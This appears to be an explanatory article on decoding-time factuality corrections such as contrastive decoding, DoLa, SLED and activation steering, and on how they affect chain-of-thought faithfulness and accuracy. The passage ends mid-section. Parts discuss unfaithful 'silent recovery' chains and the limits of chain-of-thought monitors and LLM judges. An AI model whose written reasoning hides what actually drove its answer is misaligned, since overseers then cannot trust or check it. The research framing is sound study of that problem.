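# Whether token-level factuality corrections help or harm the faithfulness of step-by-step reasoning

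## What is a token-level correction, and when is reasoning faithful?

A token-level correction changes how a language model picks its next word as it writes, and is meant to make the text more factual. Language models write one small piece of text at a time, and the result can be fluent but false. Several families of methods try to prevent this without retraining the model, by adjusting either the scores it gives to possible next words or the internal values from which it computes those scores.

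Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The chain often improves the answer, and people read it as an account of how the model got there. Because the model builds on what it has already written, a correction in the middle of a chain can change the later steps and the answer. The correction can also change how much the chain reveals about where the answer came from.

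### How a model chooses a token

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Before writing each token, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If u(w) is the logit of token w, the probability of w is exp(u(w)) divided by the sum of exp(u(v)) over all tokens v.

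Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-token vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it would produce "the" about a third of the time. Lowering the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax, brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Experimenters often prefer greedy decoding because the same context then always yields the same text, so any difference must come from what they changed.

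The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. After "all", the most probable token is "the", at 0.77. The ordinary procedure cannot go back, so a wrong word stays in the context and influences everything after it. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a related weakness of greedy decoding, in which choosing the most probable token at one position can lead away from a better sentence that begins with a less probable one. A correction that judges each token only when it is chosen can have the same problem.

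Suppose a method adds 0.5 to the logit of "the", raising it to 1.4. The probability of "the" is now 0.45, compared with 0.37 for "all", so a greedy decoder writes "the" instead of "all". The model's weights have not changed, but it will continue the sentence from a different word. Contrastive decoding changes token scores directly, favouring tokens that score higher in a preferred prediction than in a weaker one. Activation steering changes the scores indirectly, by adding a vector to the model's internal state.

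Both approaches have large literatures. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and classifies 23 as interventions on token scores and 48 as interventions on internal states. Systems that fetch documents before the model writes, or that revise its finished draft, target the same errors but are not token-level corrections.

### Chains of thought and the models that write them

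A chain of thought lets a model carry out longer reasoning as well as display it. To produce one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute before it has to write something. Writing an intermediate result lifts this limit, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, because the model can condition later computation on that result. Changing one token might therefore repair a whole argument, although the model may not use what it has written.

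The experiments use three kinds of model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, and usually also on human preferences between responses. A reasoning model has been trained further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and writes a long chain by default. The other two kinds can also produce chains if the prompt contains worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

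### The Microsoft example

Consider the question "What is the capital of the state where Microsoft was founded?" Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded the company in Albuquerque in 1975, so the right chain runs from Albuquerque to New Mexico to Santa Fe. Microsoft has had its headquarters near Seattle for decades, however, and that association makes another chain tempting: Seattle, Washington, Olympia. Suppose that a model is about to write "Seattle" and a correction puts "Albuquerque" in its place. (A city's name may take several tokens, but it is simpler here to treat it as one.)

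The model may continue from the new city to New Mexico and answer Santa Fe, as the designer of the correction hopes. Or it may write "Albuquerque" and still answer Olympia, in which case the correction has made one statement true without changing the answer.

Without any correction, the model may also write "Seattle" and still answer Santa Fe. This is silent recovery, in which the answer is right but the chain contains an error that the text never acknowledges. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from open recovery, in which the model identifies the mistake in writing before moving on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates silent recovery with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. A model gives the hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 without comment when it adds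 the sides, and gets the correct perimeter of 30. The written steps would give 33, so the correct value must have come from computation that the chain does not show.

### Factual, valid, grounded, faithful and legible

People who call a piece of reasoning "good" may have any of five properties in mind, and a correction can affect them separately.

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, and a step is valid if it follows from the steps before it. "Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington, so its founders started it there" begins with a fact but draws an invalid conclusion. In the chain from Seattle to Washington to Olympia, each step follows from the last, but the starting point is false. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that work on factual questions usually uses "validity" to mean that a step follows from earlier ones, while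 work on mathematics often uses it to mean that the calculation is correct.

A statement is grounded if a supplied document supports it, whether or not the document is true. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office, paired with a question about who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage gives a grounded answer that is no longer factual, and the passage does not support the factual answer, which is the current holder's name. If the question instead asks who held the office according to the document, the old name is the right answer, so neither property is the correct target for every task. The conflict also affects individual tokens, because a method that rewards reliance on a passage can push the model towards a wrong date in that passage.

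Groundedness and validity also differ, though both concern support from earlier text. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, a model generates the statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the question gives the true year, 1955. It is invalid if the model's earlier steps instead give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because those steps lead to 1955.

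A chain is faithful if the answer depended on its steps and the chain leaves out nothing that decided the answer. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation behind it, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) stress in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Two models could write the same chain word for word, and it could be faithful for one and not for the other, so reading a chain is not enough to tell whether it is faithful.

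Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put the idea in mathematical form. Let P be the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. Their account has three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Once one knows the chain, little uncertainty about the answer remains.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Once one knows the chain, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer.
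- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that disturbing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, it is sufficient but unnecessary if it contains everything needed to derive the answer but the model answers straight from the prompt. A chain is incomplete if someone adds a misleading hint to the prompt and the model adopts the hinted answer, but the chain barely changes and never mentions the hint. For completeness, Barez and colleagues require a chain to include the causally important internal operations, but not every operation.

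A chain of reasoning can be faithful and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes the Seattle chain and answers Olympia, but would have answered Santa Fe if "Seattle" had been replaced with "Albuquerque". The answer then depended on the written city, so the original chain was faithful in that respect despite its mistake. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason incorrectly and still be faithful, although they also include soundness among the criteria they consider jointly necessary. Nwadike and colleagues separate the two more clearly, using faithfulness for what the model relied on and validity for whether the reasoning holds up. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) applies this distinction to individual steps, contrasting the earlier steps on which a model's prediction depends with those that logically support it. The clearer separation is more useful for judging corrections, because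 a correction can make an argument sounder without changing what the answer depended on.

Legibility is whether a person, or another model acting as a monitor, can read and follow the chain. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 to 4 and explicitly leave out correctness, so the Seattle chain could earn full marks. A chain in Chinese would score 0 if the question was in English, even if it contained every step the answer depended on. With a language model as the grader, five reasoning models averaged between 97 and just under 100 percent of the maximum on hard problems they had solved. A correction applied to such models could therefore raise this score only slightly, but could lower it a good deal. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google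 DeepMind all report on legibility but define it differently, which makes scores from different developers harder to compare.

Being able to follow a chain of reasoning also does not guarantee catching its errors. Li and colleagues asked three language models to judge another model's analysis of security flaws in code, and gave the panel both the code and the reference answer. In one case the panel unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that human reviewers rejected as technically impossible. Over 59 test cases from one model, the panel's verdicts matched the human labels 42 percent of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have matched them 53 percent of the time.

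Papers in this literature use "faithful" in different senses. Huang uses it to mean agreement with a source, or groundedness. Yee and colleagues call reasoning text faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the word most commonly means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, but it can also mean representing the model's internal process. A published table can therefore show that a decoding method improves "faithfulness" even if no one tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning chain.

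### Four questions about a correction

The effect of token-level corrections on reasoning divides into four questions. One is accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. Accuracy is the easiest to measure but a poor substitute for the other three, because correct answers can come from invalid reasoning chains. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which such cases reached 51.8 percent on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

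Correcting a token may not stop an error from spreading through the steps between that token and the answer. If "Albuquerque" replaces "Seattle", the next step should change from Washington to New Mexico, but the model may not make that change. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies the same issue by inserting errors instead of correcting them, then checking whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next.

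Repeated changes to token choices can leave the prose broken or repetitive, which makes the reasoning harder to read even when its facts improve. Faithfulness is a separate property that depends on whether the corrected steps are the ones that produced the answer.

A gain on one of these can come with a loss on another. When the model writes "Seattle" but answers Santa Fe, a reader can detect the silent recovery from the text alone, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the steps do not fit together. If a correction changes "Seattle" to "Albuquerque", the chain becomes factual and valid, and accuracy stays the same. But if the model was getting Santa Fe from somewhere other than the written steps, it may still be doing so, and the reader no longer has a mismatch to detect it by.

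## How do the methods change the next token?

Each token-level correction relies on a signal in the model's own predictions or activations that tends to accompany correct tokens, and none checks "Seattle" against a list of true statements. Most methods that work on logits find this signal by comparing two predictions for the same position and favouring the tokens that score higher in one of them than in the other.

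### The contrast score

Huang gives a general score that covers many of these methods. For a candidate token w, it is

score(w) = a · log p₊(w) − b · log p₋(w)

where p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is the reference, and a and b set how heavily each one counts. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with ordinary logits. The choice of reference matters a great deal, because the contrast strengthens whatever the reference lacks.

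Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used a smaller model as the reference and set a and b to 1. They called the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. One pair was OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) and OPT-125M (125 million). They aimed to improve open-ended writing rather than factual accuracy, and reasoned that small models show the faults of large ones, such as repetition, more strongly. In their example, the expert favoured repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu". The contrast scored "1961" higher, a correct continuation to which the expert had given a probability of only 0.1.

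The ratio alone can produce absurd choices. In the same example, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both numbers are negligible, but the first is tens of thousands of times larger, so "NetMessage" scored 10.6, higher than every sensible token. The ratio can also score easy tokens too low. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was only 0.0006 and worse continuations could score higher.

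Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility mask, which keeps a token only if

p₊(w) ≥ α · (the highest probability in p₊)

They set α to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to remain a candidate. When "orn" has a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach the required 0.099, so "NetMessage" is excluded and only "orn" is left.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the strength of the contrast adjustable by setting a to 1 + β and b to β. They subtract logits instead of log-probabilities, which gives the same result because the two differ only by a constant that all tokens share. Leaving the mask aside, the new probability of a token is proportional to

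p₊(w) · (p₊(w) / p₋(w))^β

When β is 0, this gives the ordinary prediction, and as β grows, the ratio of p₊ to p₋ has more influence. Most experiments used 0.5. The weights matter most when the two predictions agree. If p₊ and p₋ are identical, weights of 1 and 1 give every unmasked token a score of 0, making them all equally likely, whereas weights of 1 + β and β return the ordinary prediction.

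The amateur model also has to be weak enough. O'Brien and Lewis found that an amateur with 1.5 billion parameters improved a 65-billion-parameter expert's performance on school mathematics, while one with 7 billion reduced it. The smaller amateur increased computation by an estimated 3.25 percent.

Their formula can also be written as the expert's logit plus β times the expert's logit minus the amateur's. This extends a line from the small model's score through the large model's. Chang, Peng and colleagues prove in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that the method can be seen as linear extrapolation to the logits of a huge, hypothetical model. They add that this extrapolation can prevent the method from producing the most obvious answers. An answer that the small model already scores highly has little room to rise, so a less likely answer that rises faster can overtake it.

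### References without the document or the retrieval heads

The reference can be the same model. Context-aware decoding runs one model twice, once with a supplied document in the prompt and once without it, and favors tokens that the document makes more likely over tokens the model would have written anyway. If someone asks the Microsoft question without a document, the two predictions are the same and the method has no effect.

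The contrast may also weaken as the chain grows, because both predictions continue from the reasoning written so far. Once an early step has copied a fact from the document, the reference prediction also has that fact in its input, so removing the document makes less difference.

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DeCoRe*, leave the prompt unchanged and disable part of the model instead. A model's layers contain many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the computation for the current one. Some, called retrieval heads, specialise in finding and copying relevant text. To identify them, Gema and colleagues use a test that hides a piece of information in a long text, and rank each head by how often it successfully copies that information. The reference is the same model with the outputs of the top-ranked heads set to zero.

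One of their examples uses a passage about baseball's Gold Glove awards, altered to name the record holder at shortstop as "Addie Horton" instead of Ozzie Smith. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered "Addie Horton", matching the altered passage. With ten retrieval heads masked, it answered "Luis Aparicio", who is third on the passage's list. The contrast therefore favours "Addie Horton", which is grounded in the passage but not factual.

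DeCoRe sets the strength of its contrast anew for each token:

score(w) = (1 + H) · log p_base(w) − H · log p_masked(w)

H is the entropy of the base model's prediction, −Σ p(w) log p(w), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, H is about 0.06. If four tokens are equally likely, H is about 1.39. The correction therefore grows with the uncertainty of the prediction, so it is weak when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong token.

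DeCoRe also treats the chain differently from context-aware decoding. Retrieval heads help a model retrieve information from its own long reasoning as well as from a document. A reference without them is worse at using the earlier steps, so the contrast can favour tokens that depend on those steps.

### DoLa step by step

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) takes the reference from an early layer of the model itself, so it needs neither a second model nor a document. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed it on the theory that factual knowledge enters the prediction mainly in the later layers. In their example about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a similar, high probability at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" climbs from the lower layers to the higher ones.

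For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. **Early readout.** Each layer updates the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers for the current position. Ordinarily, only the final state passes through the output matrix that produces logits. DoLa also passes the states of several earlier layers through it, so each of those layers yields its own prediction.
2. **Choice of layer.** DoLa compares each early prediction with the final one and picks the layer that differs most. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where P and Q are the two predictions, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(w) · log(P(w)/M(w)) over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical.
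3. **Mask.** The method discards every token whose probability at the final layer is below a tenth of the top token's.
4. **Log-ratio.** Each remaining token scores log(final probability / early probability), and softmax turns the scores into the new prediction.

Chuang and colleagues also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, using a penalty of 1.2. They added the penalty because the contrast sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of thought.

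Interpretability researchers call the early readout the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as the model's prediction at a layer, assuming that later layers add nothing more. A refinement, the tuned lens, first learns a transformation from the early state towards a final one, which makes the early predictions better calibrated. DoLa uses the logit lens without this learned transformation.

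The choice of layer is only partly automatic. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, DoLa selects from the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half, and the experimenter picks the half that works better on validation questions.

Chuang and colleagues supported choosing the most different layer by tracing the same model's answer to a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", predictions from the upper layers still differed greatly from the final one. For words such as "was" and "in", and for words copied from the question, the difference became very small from the middle layers on. If this pattern is general, the contrast can change predictions most at names and dates.

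### One step of the Microsoft example

Suppose a model is about to name the city where Microsoft was founded. The probabilities below are invented, and no other token passes the mask.

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | After DoLa | With weights 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 6% | 24% |
| Albuquerque | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 58% | 63% |
| Portland | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 36% | 13% |

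The highest final probability is 0.45, so the mask requires at least 0.045, and all three cities pass. Because softmax undoes the logarithm, each token's new probability is its ratio divided by the sum of the three ratios, which is 13.9. For "Albuquerque" this is 8 / 13.9, or about 58 percent.

A greedy decoder now writes "Albuquerque", as intended. But the probability of "Portland" has also more than tripled, from 10 to 36 percent, although Microsoft was not founded there. A model that samples its tokens would write "Portland" more than a third of the time, and might then continue to Oregon and Salem. DoLa favors tokens whose probability rises between the layers, and these can include wrong tokens.

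The last column applies O'Brien and Lewis's weights, with β at 0.5, to the same figures. "Portland" now reaches only 13 percent, because its low final probability still lowers its score. A stricter mask would also help. With α at 0.25, a token would need a probability of 0.1125, and "Portland" would be excluded.

A mask can also remove the right token. If the final layer had given "Seattle" 0.80 and "Albuquerque" 0.07, the usual threshold would have been 0.08, and the mask would have removed "Albuquerque" no matter how much its probability had risen between the layers. DoLa can therefore correct a mistake only when the final layer already gives the right token a high enough probability to pass the threshold.

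Even a successful correction may come too late. Suppose DoLa misses the first error and the model has already written that Microsoft was founded in Seattle, Washington. When the model then names the state's capital, DoLa raises "Olympia" over "Seattle", as in Chuang and colleagues' illustration. The new statement is true and follows from the previous step, but the answer to the original question is still wrong.

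### Using the change across layers

The early layer that differs most from the final one may not yet have formed a useful prediction. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PruneCD* on 1,000 trivia prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DoLa's early predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The highest possible entropy for the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early predictions were almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of their top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

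When a model's early layers give nearly uniform predictions, dividing by them leaves the order of the tokens almost unchanged. DoLa then comes close to ordinary decoding with a mask and a repetition penalty. Early layers with predictions as informative as those in the Microsoft example may be rare.

PruneCD builds its reference by skipping a few layers and running the rest. When a version skipped eight intermediate layers on the same prompts, its predictions had an average entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's. To choose the layers to skip in the final method, Yu and colleagues remove one layer at a time and find which removals most reduce the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

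Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, found further evidence of a problem with how DoLa chooses a layer. With LLaMA-2-7B, DoLa performed worse when it could choose from the whole range of layers than when it was limited to the lower half. A good selection rule should benefit from more options. Their own method, Self Logits Evolution Decoding, avoids the choice by using all the early layers.

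SLED first estimates which tokens the layers have been moving towards. For each early layer, it subtracts the final logits from that layer's logits, which records how the remaining layers changed the scores. It then measures, by cosine similarity, how well this change matches the one that would make a given token certain. Negative similarities count as zero, and the method squares the others and averages them across layers. Each of the k most probable tokens then has a weight m(w), and the weights add up to 1. The new logit is

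u'(w) = u(w) − (r / T) · (p(w) − m(w))

where u(w) is the original logit, p(w) is the final layer's probability, T is the temperature, and r sets the size of the correction. All other tokens get a very low logit, such as −1000.

In the Microsoft example, suppose the weights for Seattle, Albuquerque and Portland are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and r and T are 1. The logit of "Seattle" falls by 0.25, the logit of "Albuquerque" rises by 0.30, and the logit of "Portland" stays the same. The new probabilities are about 35, 55 and 10 percent. "Albuquerque" is again the most likely token, this time without raising "Portland". Since p and m lie between 0 and 1, no logit among the top k can move by more than r / T, whereas DoLa's log-ratio has no such limit. Zhang and colleagues keep the original logits in the formula because they regard the weights as an imperfect estimate of the truth.

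SLED can also change which calculation a model performs. In an example from *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a customer buys six toys at 10 each, with 10 percent off for buying four or more. After "6 x 10", a model may write "= 60", following a common pattern in its training data. Many intermediate layers instead predict "x", and with SLED the model writes "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54". The corrected token, a multiplication sign, states no fact but brings the discount into the reasoning. Rashtchian and Juan describe SLED as a weighted average of the layers' predictions. In the original formulation, the weighted average is of estimates made by comparing each layer with the final one.

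DeLTa extends the trend past the last layer. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line to each token's logits from a chosen middle layer upwards and read off its value at a virtual layer L:

u_L(w) = β₀(w) + β₁(w) · L

The slope β₁ is the covariance between layer number and logit, divided by the variance of the layer numbers. Suppose the logit of "Albuquerque" is 2, 3 and 4 at layers 30, 31 and 32, while the logit of "Seattle" stays at 4.2. Extrapolated to a virtual layer 33, the logit of "Albuquerque" is 5, which is higher than that of "Seattle". DeLTa then applies the same kind of mask as DoLa. He and colleagues ran the mask alone as a control, because a benefit from discarding unlikely tokens could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit from the extrapolation.

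A straight line fits only part of the path well. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained about 90 percent of the variation in the top tokens' logits near the final layer, but much less when the fit began at a lower layer. The method can also be slow. On that model, it took 153.9 milliseconds per token, compared with 30.3 for ordinary decoding. On Qwen2.5-7B, the increase was smaller, from 5.8 to 8.2 milliseconds.

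*TRACE* (2026) also treats the layers as a sequence, but scores complete candidate answers instead of single tokens. It runs the model once for each candidate and, at every layer, averages the scores of the candidate's tokens so that longer answers are not at a disadvantage.

DoLa, SLED and DeLTa all rely on the assumption that a prediction generally improves as it passes through the layers. Zhang and colleagues support this with results on 200 true statements, where the final layers of three LLaMA-2 models came closer to the right next token than any early layer did. But *Deeper is Not Always Better* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that the last layers can also spoil a good prediction from the middle layers by moving it towards generic tokens or tokens that alignment training favours. In those cases, extending the trend across layers would make the prediction even worse.

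### Steering the activations

Activation steering intervenes before the model computes its logits. *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI, 2023) looks for attention heads whose activations differ between true and false answers. It trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's activations to tell the two apart, then selects the K heads whose probes are most accurate on validation data.

While the model writes, ITI adds the same vector to a selected head's activation at every step:

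x → x + s · σ · θ

Here θ is the "truthful" direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and s is the strength. Multiplying by σ keeps the shift in proportion to how much the head normally varies. To disturb the model less, ITI leaves the other heads alone.

A probe can show that a head's activations predict truth, but the model may not use that information. Huang therefore recommends comparing the effect of pushing those activations towards truth with that of an equally large push in a random direction, to check whether any disturbance has the same result. Huang also cites a study that pushed activations from true towards false and from false towards true, and measured how the model's labelling changed. This is more direct evidence of whether the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy.

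TruthX also uses labelled data and a fixed direction. Its developers argued that editing attention heads was not enough, so the method edits all of the model's hidden states, according to *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

Liu and colleagues doubt that a fixed direction suits a chain of thought, because a hidden state plays a different role at each step. One state may help retrieve the name of a city, and another may help add two numbers. Their method, USteer, computes a new direction for every token without labelled examples, although they use validation questions to set the steering strength.

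USteer acts on a few of the upper layers. At each of them, an early readout identifies the token c with the highest logit. The method then calculates a confidence score,

g(z) = (w_c · z)² / |z|²

where z is the layer's normalised hidden state and w_c is the vector in the output matrix that produces the logit of c. The score is high when the state points in nearly the same direction as that vector. Apart from a constant factor for each token, it is the square of the cosine of the angle between them. USteer then takes one step in the direction that raises the score fastest:

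x → x + s · ∇g / |∇g|

Here x is the hidden state before normalisation, ∇g is the gradient of g with respect to x, and s is again the strength. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same size. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues measured 12.8 milliseconds per token with this method, compared with 12.5 for standard decoding and about 22 for ITI and TruthX.

In a two-dimensional example without normalisation, let the vector for "Seattle" be (1, 0), the vector for "Albuquerque" (0, 1), and the hidden state (0.6, 0.5). "Seattle" leads by 0.6 to 0.5, and the confidence score is 0.59. A step of length 0.1 moves the state to about (0.66, 0.42) and raises the score to 0.71, so the model becomes more confident in "Seattle", which is the wrong city. If "Albuquerque" had been ahead at that layer, the same step would have favoured it instead.

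USteer can therefore correct an error when the final layer would have favoured the wrong token but one of the steered layers favours the right one. When all the steered layers favour the wrong token, the step is more likely to strengthen the mistake. Liu and colleagues justify the method by arguing that confidence tends to accompany correctness. On mathematics problems with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, correct solutions had higher confidence scores than incorrect ones. The difference was clearest at the final layer but also visible in the two layers before it. This shows that confidence helps predict which answers are right, but not that raising confidence makes answers right.

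Layer disagreement and confidence are both stand-ins for truth. A token's probability may rise through the layers because the model has recalled a fact, but Huang points out that it may also rise because the model is following an instruction or growing more confident in a mistake. The two can also favour different tokens. If the upper layers already favour "Seattle", USteer pushes the model further towards it, while DoLa may favour "Albuquerque" because that token's probability has risen more. Neither method uses independent evidence about where Microsoft was founded.

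### Changing the token or changing the computation

Steering changes the forward pass, the computation from the text so far to the logits, while a logit method leaves it unchanged at the current step. Some logit methods run a second pass to obtain the reference, but they use it only to choose the token. For this reason, Huang counts DeCoRe as a decoding method even though it masks attention heads.

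The difference carries over to later tokens because a model normally stores part of its computation at each position as keys and values, which later positions read through attention. If a logit method picks the same token that the model would have chosen anyway, the next step is unchanged. If it replaces "Seattle" with "Albuquerque", the next step reads a different token, but later steps can still use the stored keys and values from the earlier positions, where the model came to favour "Seattle".

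Steering can affect later steps even when the written token stays the same. An edit at one layer changes the input to the layers above, which can change the keys and values those layers store. A model could therefore write "Seattle" as before and still give a different final answer. An edit low in the model can alter what many layers store. USteer makes its changes near the top, where only a few layers remain to pass them on.

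This affects what an experimenter can conclude when a correction changes the final answer. If a logit method is active during the chain but switched off before the answer, any change in the answer must have come through the written tokens. If it stays on, it can also alter the answer directly. With steering, the change may have come through the text, the stored activations or both, even if the steering stops before the answer begins.

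## Do they raise accuracy on problems solved step by step?

Token-level corrections have raised accuracy on some step-by-step problems and lowered it on others, usually by a few percentage points. Most of the experiments use four sets of questions:

- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts the question does not mention. One asks whether Albany in Georgia will reach a hundred thousand inhabitants before Albany in New York.
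- GSM8K has school mathematics problems in words, such as how much a farmer earns from the eggs left over after breakfast and baking.
- AQuA has algebra problems in words with five possible answers, so guessing scores about 20 percent.
- MuSiQue has questions that combine several pieces of information, as the Microsoft question does. Experimenters can supply passages to work from (open book) or make the model rely on memory (closed book).

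Accuracy counts only final answers, so it can miss errors in the reasoning. In an example that He and colleagues give of DeLTa working well, two brothers sell lemonade for $10 a gallon, spending $3 a gallon on lemons and $2 on sugar. They make a profit of $25, and the task is to find how much they spent on lemons. The profit is $5 a gallon, so they sold 5 gallons and spent $15 on lemons. With DeLTa, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that they sold 3 gallons, then multiplied by $5, the combined cost of lemons and sugar per gallon. The two mistakes cancel out, so the answer of 15 counts as correct.

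### DoLa on StrategyQA and GSM8K

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA, all base models. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 1 to 4 points at every size. On GSM8K it rose by 1 to 3 points in the three larger models and fell from 10.8 to 10.5 percent in the smallest.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Distillation Contrastive Decoding*, Phan, Tran and Phan (2024) ran DoLa on four newer base models with the best layer settings they could find, and accuracy on GSM8K fell on three of them. The table also shows results from He and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues. Each pair of numbers gives accuracy with ordinary decoding, then with DoLa.

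| Tested by | Model | Type | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | base | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-13B | base | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-33B | base | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-65B | base | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |
| Chuang and colleagues | MPT-7B | base | 59.5 → 60.3 | 8.3 → 8.0 |
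| Phan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | base | 60.0 → 64.0 | 14.3 → 14.0 |
| Phan and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | base | 65.2 → 68.5 | 29.4 → 28.8 |
| Phan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | base | 69.0 → 70.7 | 42.2 → 43.6 |
| Phan and colleagues | DeepSeek-7B | base | 60.0 → 55.1 | 12.7 → 10.4 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | base | 76.9 → 73.8 | 78.7 → 76.3 |
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B | base | 65.3 → 69.3 | 31.0 → 33.4 |
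| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | base | 64.0 → 66.4 | 42.8 → 46.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | instruction-tuned | 58.5 → 60.7 | 34.2 → 36.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | instruction-tuned | 68.6 → 66.8 | 79.9 → 78.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 72.5 → 73.4 | 91.5 → 92.2 |

DoLa raised accuracy on StrategyQA in 12 of the 15 tests, with a median change of +2.2 points. On GSM8K it raised accuracy in 8 of 15, with a median change of +0.7 points. This fits the theory behind the method, since StrategyQA depends on recalling facts while GSM8K depends more on choosing and carrying out calculations. The counts are only a rough guide because the tests differ.

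The best layers for DoLa also depend on the task. Chuang and colleagues found that the lowest group of layers worked best on a sample of GSM8K training questions, while the highest group worked best on TruthfulQA. They suggest that higher layers suit short answers made up mostly of key facts, while lower layers suit longer text, where many tokens state no fact. When they used a single fixed reference layer instead, the 10th worked best on one sample of GSM8K questions and the 2nd on another.

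The repetition penalty further complicates the comparison. It improved DoLa on both benchmarks but made ordinary decoding worse, so it was used only with DoLa. Each method therefore ran with the setting that suited it, but the gains come from DoLa and the penalty combined.

### Why contrastive decoding helped in one study and hurt in another

Two research teams tried contrastive decoding with LLaMA-65B on GSM8K and got opposite results. Chuang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as the reference, and accuracy fell from 51.2 to 44.0 percent. O'Brien and Lewis used one with 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy rose from 51.0 to 56.8 percent.

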